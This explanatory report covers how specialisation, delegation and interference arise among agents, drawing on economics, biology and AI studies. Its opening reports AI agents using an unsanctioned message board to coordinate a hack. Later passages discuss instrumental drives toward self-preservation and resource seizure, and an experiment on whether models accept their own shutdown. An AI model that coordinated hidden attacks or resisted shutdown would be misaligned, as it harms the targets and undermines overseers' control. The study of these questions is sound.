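# How division of labour, delegation and interference arise among goal-directed agents without a designer

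## What is to be explained, and the terms

Groups of people, animals and computer programs often fall into an organised pattern without anyone planning it. Some members specialise, some come to direct the others, and some mostly get in each other's way. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have studied how these patterns arise from the members' individual choices. An *agent* is a person, animal or program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A pattern is *emergent* if it arises from the agents' interactions, without a designer specifying it or anyone commanding it from outside. The question became practical for AI systems in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the company Hugging Face, according to the evaluation organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

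### Four agents and a folder

A small invented example includes most of what needs explaining. An operator starts four copies of one program, named A, B, C and D, and gives each two hundred messy data files to clean. Each agent earns a score only for its own files. The four share a folder and a machine with enough memory for one large job at a time.

After an hour, A has written a script that does the dull part of the cleaning and saved it in the folder. B and C find the script and copy it. D has begun to leave notes proposing who should handle which type of file, and B follows them. Then B and C each start a large job. B's job holds the memory that C's job needs and waits for a file that C's job has locked. Neither job finishes, and the operator asked for none of this.

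*Division of labour* is a lasting pattern in which different agents do different tasks. The hour just described does not yet show this pattern, because A wrote only one script, perhaps by luck, and B and C became more alike by copying it. To show division of labour, an observer would record who does what over a long period and test whether knowing the agent helps predict the task. The differences must be larger and last longer than chance would produce, since even four agents picking tasks at random would differ a little over any short period.

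*Delegation* means that one agent hands a subtask to another and relies on the result. D's notes to B may qualify. The evidence would be that B does the subtask and D uses the result instead of doing that part itself. Withholding B's result is a good check, because D's work should then stall. A note in a folder would hardly meet the stricter definition in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, which also requires passing on authority and responsibility so that somebody is accountable for the outcome.

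B's use of A's script is a different case, because B relies on A but neither gave the other a task. *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (Castelfranchi, 1997) starts its account of social behaviour from interference and dependence, and argues that a structure of dependence can emerge spontaneously, without the agents being aware of it. If A rewrites its script, B's and C's work may break, although the three never agreed on anything.

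*Interference* occurs when one agent's actions lower another's chance of reaching its goal, whether or not anyone intends it, as with B and C on the machine. An observer can measure it by comparing how often B succeeds alone with how often B succeeds when C is present. Avoiding interference has a *coordination cost*, which is the time and effort that go into briefing, waiting, checking and repairing conflicts instead of the task. For example, D spends time and effort writing notes, as does everyone who reads them. C has so far taken A's script and given nothing back. If C continues like that, it is *free-riding*, which means using what others contribute while contributing little.

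In a *layered organisation*, some agents mainly direct or assist others, who may in turn direct more. D would become a *coordinator* if it began to spend much of its effort assigning or combining the others' work, and a further layer would appear if B then split its own share among helpers. To identify layers, an observer needs a record of who assigns work to whom. Assignments in a layered group continue to run mostly one way over time, while peers assign work to each other.

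The folder is a *shared medium*, a place that several agents can read and change. Message boards and physical sites can also be shared media. One agent can affect another through a shared medium without addressing that agent or being active at the same time. For example, A may have stopped running long before C opens the script.

This report discusses two kinds of artificial agent. The first is a program trained by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number as its reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. Such a program can start from random behaviour and be trained without any human language. The second kind, a language-model agent, is built around a model that learned to continue text from an enormous body of human writing. Developers give it tools to run commands,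 edit files or send messages, and usually train it with reinforcement learning as well. Its training text is full of teams, managers and queues, which is important for the rest of this report.

### Other agents as means

An action is *instrumental* if an agent does it to reach some other goal, not for its own sake. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One was a drive to acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) explained that systems would have this drive because more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal.

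Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into what he named the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because these raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. His candidates were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning and information, better technology, and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because nobody would say people have a drive to file a tax return, though most have good reason to, whatever else they want from life.

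The machine's memory in the invented case is a convergent resource. It would be useful to B and C whatever their files contained, and even if they had quite different jobs. Agents with unrelated goals can therefore compete for the same resource.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) briefly linked resources to organisation. He imagined a chess robot whose only aim is to win games. Money would help the robot by paying for chess books and tutors. A tutor is another agent, and the robot needs the tutor's knowledge, but it doesn't have to care about the tutor. Omohundro also mentioned copies of a system and proxy agents that promote its goals, and he listed trade, along with manipulation and theft, among the ways to get resources and information from others.

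Bostrom argued that an agent with reliable expert advice at hand may have little need for knowledge of its own, and may prefer to have less of it because knowledge takes time and effort to acquire. This begins a division of labour, since one agent leaves something unlearned because another has learned it. The coordination cost is the time and effort spent briefing the other agent, waiting for it and checking its answer. Asking is worthwhile only when this is less than the time and effort of doing the work oneself.

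The same reasoning also gives agents a reason to interfere with one another. Omohundro pointed out that a system that acquires a resource early can use it for longer and keep others from using it. The instrumental argument alone therefore leads us to expect both helping and hoarding. *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, a short forum post, suggests how to guess where each will appear. As a group grows and its goals become more varied, only the most general actions remain useful to every member. Among these, a coalition should favour acquiring things that members can share without loss, such as administrator credentials, over things they must split, such as money. A's script is like the credentials, because copying it takes nothing from A, while the machine's memory must be split. This is conjecture. The post assumes that the agents' goals do not conflict, and concedes that one version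 of the idea is trivial and another empirically false.

Two papers give stronger reasons for caution about the whole argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that certain things would raise the chances of many goals being realised from the claim that agents will pursue those things. Bostrom's thesis combines the two, but the second does not follow from the first, because an agent may fail to notice an advantage or have habits that lead it elsewhere. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) shows formally that neither power nor any other convergent goal ranks all of an agent's options, so in many situations convergence does not help to predict the agent's choice. The prediction is sharper where an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. For example, D could add to its means by writing notes, improving the script or seizing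 the machine, but the thesis does not rank these options.

Bostrom allowed that agents competing with others of similar powers may not find it worthwhile to invest in more resources, and that strategic considerations complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands. This report concerns several agents of similar powers in one environment, so both caveats apply. Instrumental convergence gives agents a motive to use other agents, but it does not determine what organisation, if any, will result.

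### Three explanations, and how to separate them

Suppose D keeps handing out work for a week. The explanation may be instrumental, meaning that D delegates because B returns cleaned files and D's score rises, and would stop if it did not. Or D may be showing *trained-in behaviour*, which an AI agent brings from its training data or training rewards. In that case, D has learned from thousands of accounts of project managers and acts like one whether or not this raises its score. The third possibility is hidden design. Perhaps the operator's prompt calls D the "lead", or D's tools include a command for assigning tasks, and then the layers are not emergent. Hidden design is a real concern with commercial systems because, as Tomašev and colleagues observe, delegation in present multi-agent systems is largely hard-coded.

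To test the instrumental explanation, the operator can change the scoring so that D gains nothing from B's work, keep everything else the same, and give D time to notice. If D stops coordinating, the payoff was the reason it coordinated. If D continues, training or design is the better guess.

This test is easy to get wrong in practice. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, consider an agent that gives up some reward so that another agent gets more. The giver may be concerned for the other agent, expect a favour in return, or share the other's goals. Perrault and Wilder suggest changing one thing at a time. An experimenter can keep the partner the same and vary only whether future partners will learn of the choice. If behaviour changes, reputation was part of the reason. The experimenter can also set the interests of two copies of one model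 against each other. An agent that helped its copy because the two wanted the same things should then stop, while one that helped out of concern for the group should continue.

Perrault and Wilder tested the approach on three current models. In their simulated environment, each model earned credits by completing tasks, paid ten credits a round for upkeep, and faced shutdown if its balance fell below zero. Each model chose between options that set the work and pay for itself and another model. When the models were told that future partners would see their past choices, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put more weight on the other model's credits, and GLM 5.3 gave more to models unlike itself. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every partner whether or not it was told this. An observer who saw only the choices made under that announcement might have thought all three models were the same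 kind of cooperator.

A small design choice can also change how an agent behaves. GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if 10,000 extra credits went to a model the prompt called its "continuation". It almost never accepted when the prompt called the other model a "fork", although the rest of the description was identical. Perrault and Wilder do not claim that these tendencies would hold elsewhere. They think current models lack stable dispositions in this area, and the setting was plainly artificial.

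Researchers can rule out trained-in imitation of human institutions by using agents that never saw human text, such as reinforcement-learning programs that start from random behaviour. If a coordinator appears among these agents, payoffs are enough to produce one. This does not explain why a particular language-model agent coordinates, since the same behaviour can have different causes in different agents. Failure to find a coordinator is even weaker evidence, because the programs may have learned too little. Somebody also chose the rewards and built the environment, so design can still influence the result.

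To check for hidden design, the operator removes the role names and the assignment command, gives all four agents the same prompt, and watches whether any of them starts coordinating anyway. Finding every hint is difficult, since even a folder with subfolders named "plan" and "tasks" is a kind of instruction.

Reading the agents' reasoning helps to explain their behaviour, up to a point. Perrault and Wilder checked whether the models mentioned the motive that the experiment had manipulated. For GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning they could see, most of the change in behaviour came in answers that mentioned it. For GPT-5.6 Sol they had only summaries, and several clear shifts in behaviour were barely reflected in them.

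The explanations can also be true together. D may start coordinating because it has read about managers and continue because it benefits from doing so. In that case, removing the benefit will weaken the behaviour without ending it.

### Good for the group, or worth keeping for each agent

None of these explanations appeals to the good of the group, because an arrangement can be good for a group while some member has reason to abandon it. Say that A's script needs upkeep, which takes A 60 minutes a day and saves each of the four agents, A included, 30 minutes. The group gains 4 × 30 − 60 = 60 minutes, but A loses 30. In general, if the upkeep takes one agent time *c* and saves each of *n* agents time *b*, the group gains when *nb* > *c*, but the agent who does the work gains only when *b* > *c*. When *b* lies between *c*/*n* and *c*, every agent wants the script maintained but would rather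 somebody else did it, so free-riding is likely.

The reverse happens too. Suppose an agent can save itself five minutes by reserving the machine before it needs it, but this delays the other three agents by ten minutes in total. If all four do this, each saves five minutes and loses ten. Yet none can gain by stopping alone, since it would give up its five minutes and still lose the ten. Economists call an arrangement in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour a Nash equilibrium, and the definition doesn't require the arrangement to be a good one. Omohundro made a similar point that when a system with many components behaves irrationally, the cause is often a conflict between parts that are each behaving rationally.

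Omohundro describes a single rational agent as moving resources between its subsystems until a little more would do equal good in each. Among separate agents, this balancing happens only if a coordinator, a price or an agreement brings it about. Even then, a larger total benefit may not leave every agent better off. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, for example, but Bostrom notes that handloom weavers may have had good reasons to oppose the looms, because they expected their skills to lose value.

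So the fact that a team finishes sooner with a coordinator does not by itself explain why any agent coordinates. The coordinator needs an incentive, or training or design has to replace one. If the operator scored all four agents on their joint output, A would compare *nb* with *c* and keep the script in order. Repeated dealings can have a similar effect if B and C do A favours in return. But even when every agent has reason to keep an arrangement, those reasons may not determine who does what, since four identical agents could settle on D as coordinator as easily as on A.

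## Models of specialisation among similar agents

Agents that start alike have no obvious reason to end up doing different work, since the best use of one agent's time should also be the best use of another's. Economists have mostly answered that concentrating on one task makes an agent more productive, so a group gains when its members choose different tasks. Biologists have added that small accidents can grow into lasting roles even without this gain.

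### Smith's three gains and the market

Adam Smith gave the classic economic account in *Of the Division of Labor*, the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He described a pin factory where ten men shared about eighteen operations, such as drawing out the wire, cutting it and putting on the head. Together they could make 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought that a man working alone, without training in the trade, could not make twenty pins a day, and perhaps not one.

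This comparison exaggerates the gain, because the men in the factory knew the trade and the imagined man working alone did not. Smith's figures for nails give a fairer comparison. A smith who made nails as only part of his work could make 800 to 1,000 a day, while boys who had only ever made nails could make over 2,300. Specialising therefore roughly doubled or tripled the output of someone who already knew the work.

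Smith attributed the increase to skill, time saved on switching tasks, and invention. The nail-makers illustrate skill. His example of switching was the country weaver who also farms and loses time going between loom and field. He thought people dawdle when they change tasks even within one workshop. His example of invention was a boy who had to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy noticed that a string tied from the valve's handle to another part of the machine would do this for him, and went off to play.

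These gains vary with the kind of agent. An agent becomes more skilled only if it retains what it practises, so a program that no longer learns can improve only through the notes and tools it keeps. It might still save time by not switching between tasks. An invention can also help agents that never specialised, as when the other agents in the shared folder copied the cleaning script.

In *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, Smith described the division of labour as the slow, unplanned consequence of a human propensity to exchange things. He argued in *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market* that the opportunity to exchange also limits it. A full-time nailer would make 300,000 nails a year, but in the remote Highlands of Scotland he could not sell even 1,000, a single day's work. Farmers there had to be their own butchers, bakers and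 brewers. Cheaper transport extends the market, and Smith calculated that six or eight men with a ship could move as much between London and Edinburgh as a hundred men with fifty waggons.

Specialisation also depends on when tasks arise. Smith noted that the same man often ploughs, sows and reaps, because these jobs come in different seasons and none could occupy him all year.

### When specialists beat generalists

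We can use a simple model to find how large the gain from concentrating effort has to be. Suppose two identical agents each have one unit of effort to split between two tasks, A and B. Effort *x* on a task yields *x*^*k*, and the group's output is the total yield from A multiplied by the total yield from B, so it is zero if either is zero. If *k* is above 1, returns are accelerating, meaning that doubling the effort more than doubles the yield. If *k* is below 1, returns are diminishing.

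Two generalists each put half their effort into each task. The total for each task is 2 × 0.5^*k*, and the group's output is 4 × 0.25^*k*. Two specialists, one on each task, produce 1 × 1 = 1. Specialists produce more than generalists when *k* is above 1, less when it is below 1, and the same amount when it is 1.

| *k* | Two generalists | One generalist, one specialist | Two specialists, different tasks |
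|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.21 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1 |

At *k* = 1, any switching cost gives specialists the advantage. If each generalist loses a tenth of its effort switching tasks, the output of two generalists falls from 1 to 0.81. With the same loss, specialists produce more even under slightly diminishing returns, as long as *k* is above about 0.87. Researchers have since tested the effect of switching costs on evolving digital organisms.

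Kramer and Kümmerli (2021), in *Losing out to improve group fitness*, link Smith's economics to biology through his account of skill, which is one reason to expect accelerating returns. Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, give two more. A task may take a large fixed effort to start, or two tasks may interfere with each other. For example, photosynthesis in cyanobacteria releases oxygen, which degrades the enzymes that some of these microbes use to capture nitrogen.

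The table also shows that at *k* = 1.5, two specialists produce twice as much as two generalists, but output falls slightly if only one agent specialises. Two generalists are therefore in a Nash equilibrium even if both care only about the group's output. To do better, they must both specialise at the same time and pick different tasks. If each chose a task by tossing a coin, they would choose the same one half the time and produce nothing, so their average output would be 0.5, the same as that of two generalists.

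Larger groups lose a smaller share of their output when random choices divide them unevenly between tasks. If ten agents choose their tasks by coin toss, their average output is 22.5, compared with 25 for an even split and 12.5 for ten generalists at *k* = 1.5. Chance also harms small groups in a related way. In *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution*, an overview of research on many species, Taborsky, Fewell and colleagues (2025) write that members of small groups have to switch tasks more often when the demand for different kinds of work varies.

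### Specialising without accelerating returns

Accelerating returns are not the only route to specialisation. Rueffler, Hermisson and Wagner (2012), in *Evolution of functional specialization and division of labor*, analysed specialised parts throughout biology, including enzymes, limbs and members of a colony. As Cooper and colleagues restate their results, any of three conditions can favour specialisation:

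- accelerating returns, so that an agent gains more from each further bit of effort on the same task;
- existing differences that suit some agents to one task and others to another;
- synergy, meaning that one agent's specialising is worth more when another specialises in the complementary task.

Several conditions can hold at once. In the two-agent example at *k* = 1.5, specialisation requires both accelerating returns and synergy, because neither agent can improve the output by specialising unless the other does too.

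A difference in position can be enough to make agents with the same abilities specialise. Cooper and colleagues modelled a branching group of identical cells, in which some cells have three neighbours and others two. Each cell divides its effort between reproducing and making a substance that helps cells survive, and shares some of the substance with its neighbours. Cells with three neighbours receive more of it, so they do better by concentrating on reproducing, while those with two do better by concentrating on making the substance.

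Cooper and colleagues also showed how synergy can favour specialists under constant or even diminishing returns. In a version with two cells, each cell contributes its chance of survival multiplied by its number of offspring, and effort turns into the helpful substance or into offspring at a constant rate. Two generalists that split their effort evenly contribute 0.5 × 0.5 each, or 0.5 in total. If one cell only helps and the other only reproduces, the helper contributes nothing because it has no offspring. The reproducer has one unit of offspring, and its chance of survival is *λ*, the share of the substance that the helper passes on, so the total is *λ*. Specialists therefore contribute more than generalists if the helper passes on more than half of what it makes.

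In a group of *n* cells that all share with one another, the share has to exceed (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is nine-tenths for ten cells. Diminishing returns raise the threshold. If effort *x* yields √*x* of the substance, two full specialists beat the best pair of generalists only when *λ* is above about 0.77.

The cells also need some way to settle which of them does what. If each of the two cells chose its role at random, half the pairs would be two helpers or two reproducers and leave no surviving offspring. The average would be *λ*/2, which is never more than the generalists' 0.5. Cooper and colleagues proved more generally that, without accelerating returns, random roles cannot favour a division of labour in any group structure. Some signal or cue must already exist or evolve alongside the division of labour. A cell could respond to its number of neighbours or the local concentration of some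 resource, so the cue need not come from a coordinator.

### Agents that keep their own output

These biological results concern groups of genetically identical cells and measure success by the group's total fitness. A helper that leaves no offspring loses nothing by this measure, because its genes survive in the other cells. Most people and many programs, however, keep what they produce and have their own goals.

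Now suppose each of the two agents wants a high payoff for itself, equal to the amount of A it holds multiplied by the amount of B it holds. At *k* = 2, a generalist working alone makes 0.25 of each and gets 0.0625. Two specialists that swap half their output each hold 0.5 of A and 0.5 of B, so each gets 0.25, four times as much. But a specialist that cannot trade gets nothing, because it holds only A or only B.

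An agent that specialises therefore risks not finding a trading partner. At *k* = 2, specialising is worthwhile if the chance of a fair trade is above 25 per cent. At *k* = 1.2 the gain is smaller, and the agent needs a chance of about 76 per cent. Smith's Highland nailer faced this problem, since he would go hungry if he could not sell his nails.

Specialising can also leave an agent with poor terms of trade. A partner could offer a specialist only 0.05 of B for half of its A. Accepting gives the specialist 0.025, less than half of what it would have earned as a generalist, but refusing gives it zero because it has already specialised. Economists call this a hold-up problem. An agent that foresees it may choose not to specialise, although both sides would gain from a fair agreement. Having several possible partners reduces this risk, which is another reason a larger market encourages specialisation.

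Sharing all output equally would remove the need to bargain but bring back free-riding. Trust and enforceable contracts reduce both problems. Without them, trade can favour the stronger side. Taborsky and colleagues note that unequal exchanges, within groups and between species, can allow manipulation and coercion. They also cite research finding that social norms and power, as well as efficiency, influence who does which work in human households.

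### Response thresholds

The models so far describe when specialising would be beneficial, but not how an ant, which presumably does no such calculation, comes to specialise. Response-threshold models offer a mechanism in which an agent responds to the need for a task, such as feeding hungry larvae, once that need exceeds its own threshold.

In Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg's 1996 model, the chance that an agent takes up a task is *s*²/(*s*² + *θ*²), where *s* is the strength of the need and *θ* is the agent's threshold, the value of *s* at which this chance is 0.5. If *s* = 4, an agent with a threshold of 2 has a chance of 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8, and one with a threshold of 8 has a chance of 16/(16 + 64) = 0.2.

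Doing the task reduces the need, and this feedback increases the relative difference between the agents. If the more responsive agent brings *s* down to 2, its chance of starting work falls to 0.5 and the other agent's falls to about 0.06. It is then over eight times as likely to start as the other agent, up from four times. If an experimenter removes the responsive agent, the need builds up, and by the time *s* reaches 16, the remaining agent has a 0.8 chance of taking over. The group thus has specialists and reserves although no agent assigns work or knows what the others are doing. Bonabeau, Deneubourg and Theraulaz found that a model of this kind could account for observations that the biologist Edward Wilson published in 1984.

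Fixed thresholds explain how agents that already differ divide the work, but not why they differ. In *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg (1998) therefore let the thresholds change. A worker's threshold for a task falls at a learning rate *ξ* while it does that task and rises at a forgetting rate *φ* while it does anything else. If the worker spends a fraction *x* of its time on the task, the threshold changes by (1 − *x*)*φ* − *xξ* per unit of time, but stays between a fixed minimum and maximum.

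The threshold therefore falls whenever *x* exceeds *φ*/(*φ* + *ξ*). In the main simulation the learning rate was 10 and the forgetting rate 1, so the dividing line was 1/11, or about 9 per cent of a worker's time. A worker just above the line becomes more responsive, does the task more often and moves further above it. Its work also reduces the need that the others encounter, so they tend to fall below the line.

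Theraulaz and colleagues simulated five identical workers and two tasks. Every threshold started at 500 on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and every worker started by spending a tenth of its time on each task. The workers differed only through small random disturbances, which represented slight differences in the conditions each might meet. Three workers became specialists in one task and two in the other. The three spent about 55 per cent of their time on their main task and the two about 80 per cent, and all five spent about 5 per cent on the other task. The total time spent on each task was equal, although the model had no rule for balancing it.

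In the model by Theraulaz and colleagues, practice makes a worker more willing to do a task but no better at it, because efficiency is constant and equal for all workers. Lasting roles can therefore form without any of the productivity gains Smith described, so finding stable specialists does not show that the group produces more because of them.

Roles also depend on how quickly workers forget. In simulations with 100 workers, Theraulaz and colleagues varied the forgetting rate while keeping the sum of the learning and forgetting rates at 11. With a forgetting rate below 0.4, all the workers became specialists, meaning that they had a low threshold for a task. Clear differences between workers appeared from 0.4 to 2. Above 2, a worker had to spend more than 18 per cent of its time on a task to keep its threshold from rising, and no specialists formed.

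Removing specialists and later returning them could distinguish changing thresholds from fixed ones. Theraulaz and colleagues did this in the simulation with the 50 specialists in one task. The remaining workers began to take over when the absence lasted more than 1,700 time steps. If it lasted more than 3,700, they tended to keep the task after the specialists returned. With fixed thresholds, the replacements should step back however long the absence had been. Biologists have tested threshold models on real ants and bees, where age and genes can also produce different roles.

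The choice of mechanism still matters, because building a threshold rule into a model already supplies much of the explanation. *Implications of Behavioral Architecture for the Evolution of Self-Organized Division of Labor* (2012) instead let small artificial neural networks evolve to control the workers. The simplest networks failed to produce specialists or a suitable distribution of workers over tasks, while networks with an added feedback connection had a much greater capacity to evolve both. So similarity and repeated contact with the same tasks are not enough for specialisation, which also depends on how the agents are built.

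### The cost of coordinating specialists

Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that the cost of coordinating specialists limits the division of labour more often than the size of the market does. Smith's market limit implies roughly that, if concentrating makes agents more productive, a group will divide its work as finely as its numbers allow, with the market setting those numbers. Coordination costs stop the division before that point.

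Their model starts with identical workers and a product that requires many tasks. In a team of *n*, each worker handles 1/*n* of the tasks. A worker with fewer tasks has more time for each, and can split that time between learning the task and doing it. Output from a task is proportional to *T* raised to the power 1 + *θ*, where *T* is the time available for the task and *θ* now measures how much learning helps. This is the accelerating-returns condition again, with *k* = 1 + *θ*, so any useful learning gives specialists an advantage.

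Becker and Murphy weigh this gain against a coordination cost that grows with the number of specialists, *n*. This cost includes shirking, hold-up, misunderstandings, and breakdowns when one specialist's part goes wrong. If *B*(*n*) is the gross output per member and *C*(*n*) is the coordination cost per member, the team should grow until one more specialist would add as much to *C* as to *B*.

For example, let *B* be 8√*n* and let *C* be *n*. A worker alone nets 7, each member of a team of four nets 12, and each member of a team of sixteen nets 16. With twenty-five members the figure falls to 15, because briefing and checking now grow faster than output. The best size is sixteen however large the market is, unless fewer than sixteen workers are available. It is sensitive to the coordination cost, dropping to four if that cost doubles to 2*n* and rising to sixty-four if it halves.

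Becker and Murphy used the model to reinterpret familiar cases. Most paediatricians in a city do not specialise in one childhood disease, although they would learn more about it if they did. Parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Narrow specialists do exist for liver disease and cancer, which require more knowledge. A historian who specialised in a period of only a few years would have to coordinate constantly with historians of the years before and after.

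They also asked why the pin factories in Smith's England did not combine and divide the work further, since each served only part of the market. Similarly, any large city has many doctors or translators with almost the same skills who compete for the same customers. If only the size of the market limited specialisation, we would expect them to have divided the field among themselves.

Becker and Murphy acknowledge that the competing doctors may differ in quality or serve separate neighbourhoods, in which case market size could still limit specialisation. Cities have larger markets than small towns, but they also make specialists easier to coordinate, so high specialisation in cities fits both theories. The examples show that coordination costs can limit specialisation, but not how often they do.

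Greater knowledge, by contrast, favours more specialisation. Becker and Murphy assume that general knowledge makes learning a particular task more productive, which raises the gain from a larger team. They cite American physicians, of whom probably no more than 15 per cent were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 per cent when Becker and Murphy were writing. Specialisation also gives workers more reason to invest in knowledge, so knowledge and specialisation can increase each other.

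Becker and Murphy assume that actual teams reach the efficient size, which they think is a good approximation where firms and workers compete. Agents that merely share an environment may face no such competition. Suppose that each agent in the numerical example considers only half of the coordination cost because the other half falls on its fellow agents. Every member then prefers a team of sixty-four. But at that size the full coordination cost is 64 per member, which equals what each member produces, so nobody gains anything from the team.

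## Models of copied discoveries and contested resources

Agents that use the same resources can help or hinder one another without forming a team. The outcome depends on whether those resources are what economists call rival, meaning that one agent's use leaves less for the rest. The machine's memory is rival, while the cleaning script is non-rival.

### Rogers's paradox

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that a group can gain nothing from free copying, even though it lets everyone benefit from one agent's work. He imagined an animal, the "snerdwump", that lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps learn what to do by investigating the environment themselves, and others copy a random member of the previous generation.

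Suppose the right behaviour is worth *b* = 10 and investigating reduces the payoff by *c* = 3. A discoverer always finds the right behaviour and earns *b* − *c* = 7, whatever the others do. A copier does not investigate, so it earns the full 10 if the environment has stayed the same since somebody discovered the behaviour, and on average nothing if the environment has changed. If *q* is the chance that a copied behaviour is still current, a copier earns 10*q* on average.

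This chance falls as copiers multiply, because a copier may copy another copier, who copied a third, and the original discovery gets older with each step. Suppose that a share *p* of the population copies and that the environment changes with probability *u* in each generation. The discovery is one generation old with probability 1 − *p*, two generations old with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and so on. It also has to survive every one of those generations, with a chance of 1 − *u* each time. Adding up the possibilities gives

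*q* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

With a 10 per cent chance of change per generation, the payoffs are as follows.

| Share who copy | Chance that a copied behaviour is current | Copier earns | Discoverer earns | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 90% | 9.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 87% | 8.7 | 7 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 8.2 | 7 | 7.6 |
| 74% | 70% | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 47% | 4.7 | 7 | 5.0 |

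When copiers are rare, they earn more than discoverers, so copying spreads until copiers also earn only 7. This happens when 70 per cent of what they copy is current. Everyone then earns the same as before copying existed. A steadier environment only increases the number of copiers. If the chance of change is 1 per cent, about 98 per cent of the population copies, and they still earn 7. If the chance is 30 per cent or more, copying never has an advantage.

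The group would do best with slightly fewer than half its members copying. Beyond that point, each new copier still gains, but it makes everyone else's information a little older, and the others together lose more than it gains. The copiers are free-riding on discoveries. Discoveries are non-rival, so copying a behaviour doesn't use it up, but fresh information about whether the behaviour still works can run out.

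In Rogers's own version, a wrong behaviour loses as much as a right one gains, and an outdated behaviour is right half the time by chance. At the balance point, only 70 per cent of what copiers copy is current, so they behave correctly 85 per cent of the time, and the payoffs are the same.

Rogers thought culture had plainly helped people settle new habitats, so he reasoned that his model must omit whatever makes it useful. In the model, successful individuals are no more likely than others to be copied, and nobody improves on what they copy. Agents that share scripts, by contrast, can pick the script with the best results and repair its faults. If they do, its value grows with use instead of decaying.

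*The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies* (2009), which describes copiers as "information scroungers", used a spatial model in which agents learn from those nearby. It found conditions under which copying spreads even though it leaves the average agent worse off than if everyone explored.

### Copying first and exploring on failure

In Rogers's model, each animal is either a copier or a discoverer for life. *Rogers paradox a solution* points out that this is unrealistic, because most organisms that can learn for themselves can also learn from others. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) studied agents that copy first and explore only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory, in *Critical social learning*.

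With the same numbers, such an agent earns 10 when the copied behaviour works. When it fails, the agent gives up 3 to explore and earns 7. Its average is 10*q* + 7(1 − *q*), or 7 + 3*q*, which is above 7 if copying ever works. If everyone follows this rule, everyone ends each generation with the right behaviour, so a copy fails only when the environment has just changed. The average rises to 9.7. A pure copier in this population would earn 9 and a pure discoverer 7, so neither type can spread.

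These figures assume that testing a copied behaviour does not reduce the payoff. If a test reduces it by *d*, the critical copier earns 9.7 − *d*, while a pure copier, who skips the test, still earns 9. Testing is worthwhile only if *d* is below 0.7. In general the limit is *u*(*b* − *c*), the chance that the copy has gone bad multiplied by the value of replacing it. This limit is lower when copies have been more reliable, so agents have less reason to check them.

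Agents can easily detect the fault in a script that crashes on a new file type, but a script that quietly deletes a column may spread through the whole group. Enquist and colleagues found that critical copying always does better than pure copying and typically better than pure exploring. Other strategies can displace it when copying is very inaccurate, when the environment is highly variable, or when copying takes much more effort than exploring.

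Critical copying raises everyone's payoff without producing any division of labour, since all the agents follow the same rule. It still wastes effort, because when the environment changes, every agent finds that the copied behaviour fails and loses 3 units of payoff by exploring. If one explored while the others waited to copy it, a group of ten would lose 3 units instead of 30, but each agent would prefer to wait.

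*Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* describes a different way specialists can arise. Its model has a more complex environment and agents with limited cognitive resources, so no agent can learn everything for itself. Agents that both explore and copy can specialise, and through them copying evolves and raises the population's fitness. In the shared folder, A might study dates and B addresses, and each could copy the other's solution. Researchers later used a computer tournament to compare many more rules for when to copy.

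### Finders and joiners

Behavioural ecologists use a related model, the producer–scrounger game, for animals that feed in groups. Producers search for food, and scroungers watch for others' finds and join them. Barnard and Sibly published a general version of the game in 1981 and applied it to captive flocks of house sparrows. Teaching material from the Cultural Evolution Society presents whether to join others' discoveries as an important choice for any forager.

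Suppose a flock of ten birds contains producers, which search for food, and scroungers, which join them to eat it. Each producer finds one patch of 20 seeds a day, eats 4 before the scroungers arrive, and shares the other 16 equally with all of them. With three producers and seven scroungers, a producer gets 4 + 16/8 = 6 seeds, and a scrounger gets 16/8 = 2 seeds from each of the three patches, also 6. Producers get more than scroungers if there are only two producers, and less if there are four. If birds tend to switch to whichever role gets more food, the flock should settle near three producers.

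This is much worse for the flock than having no scroungers, when ten producers would eat 20 seeds each. In Rogers's model, a discoverer keeps its 7 however many others copy, and copying brings everyone back to what a lone explorer earns. The birds fall far below that level because a scrounger eats seeds that the producer would have eaten.

The split between finders and joiners is a division of labour if the same birds keep the same roles. The game fixes only the proportions, and the average outcome would be similar if every bird searched on three days out of ten. Something else has to keep individuals in their roles, such as a difference in ability or the changing thresholds described in the previous section. Even with stable roles, specialisation here only divides the food that the searchers find, and it leaves the flock with less food.

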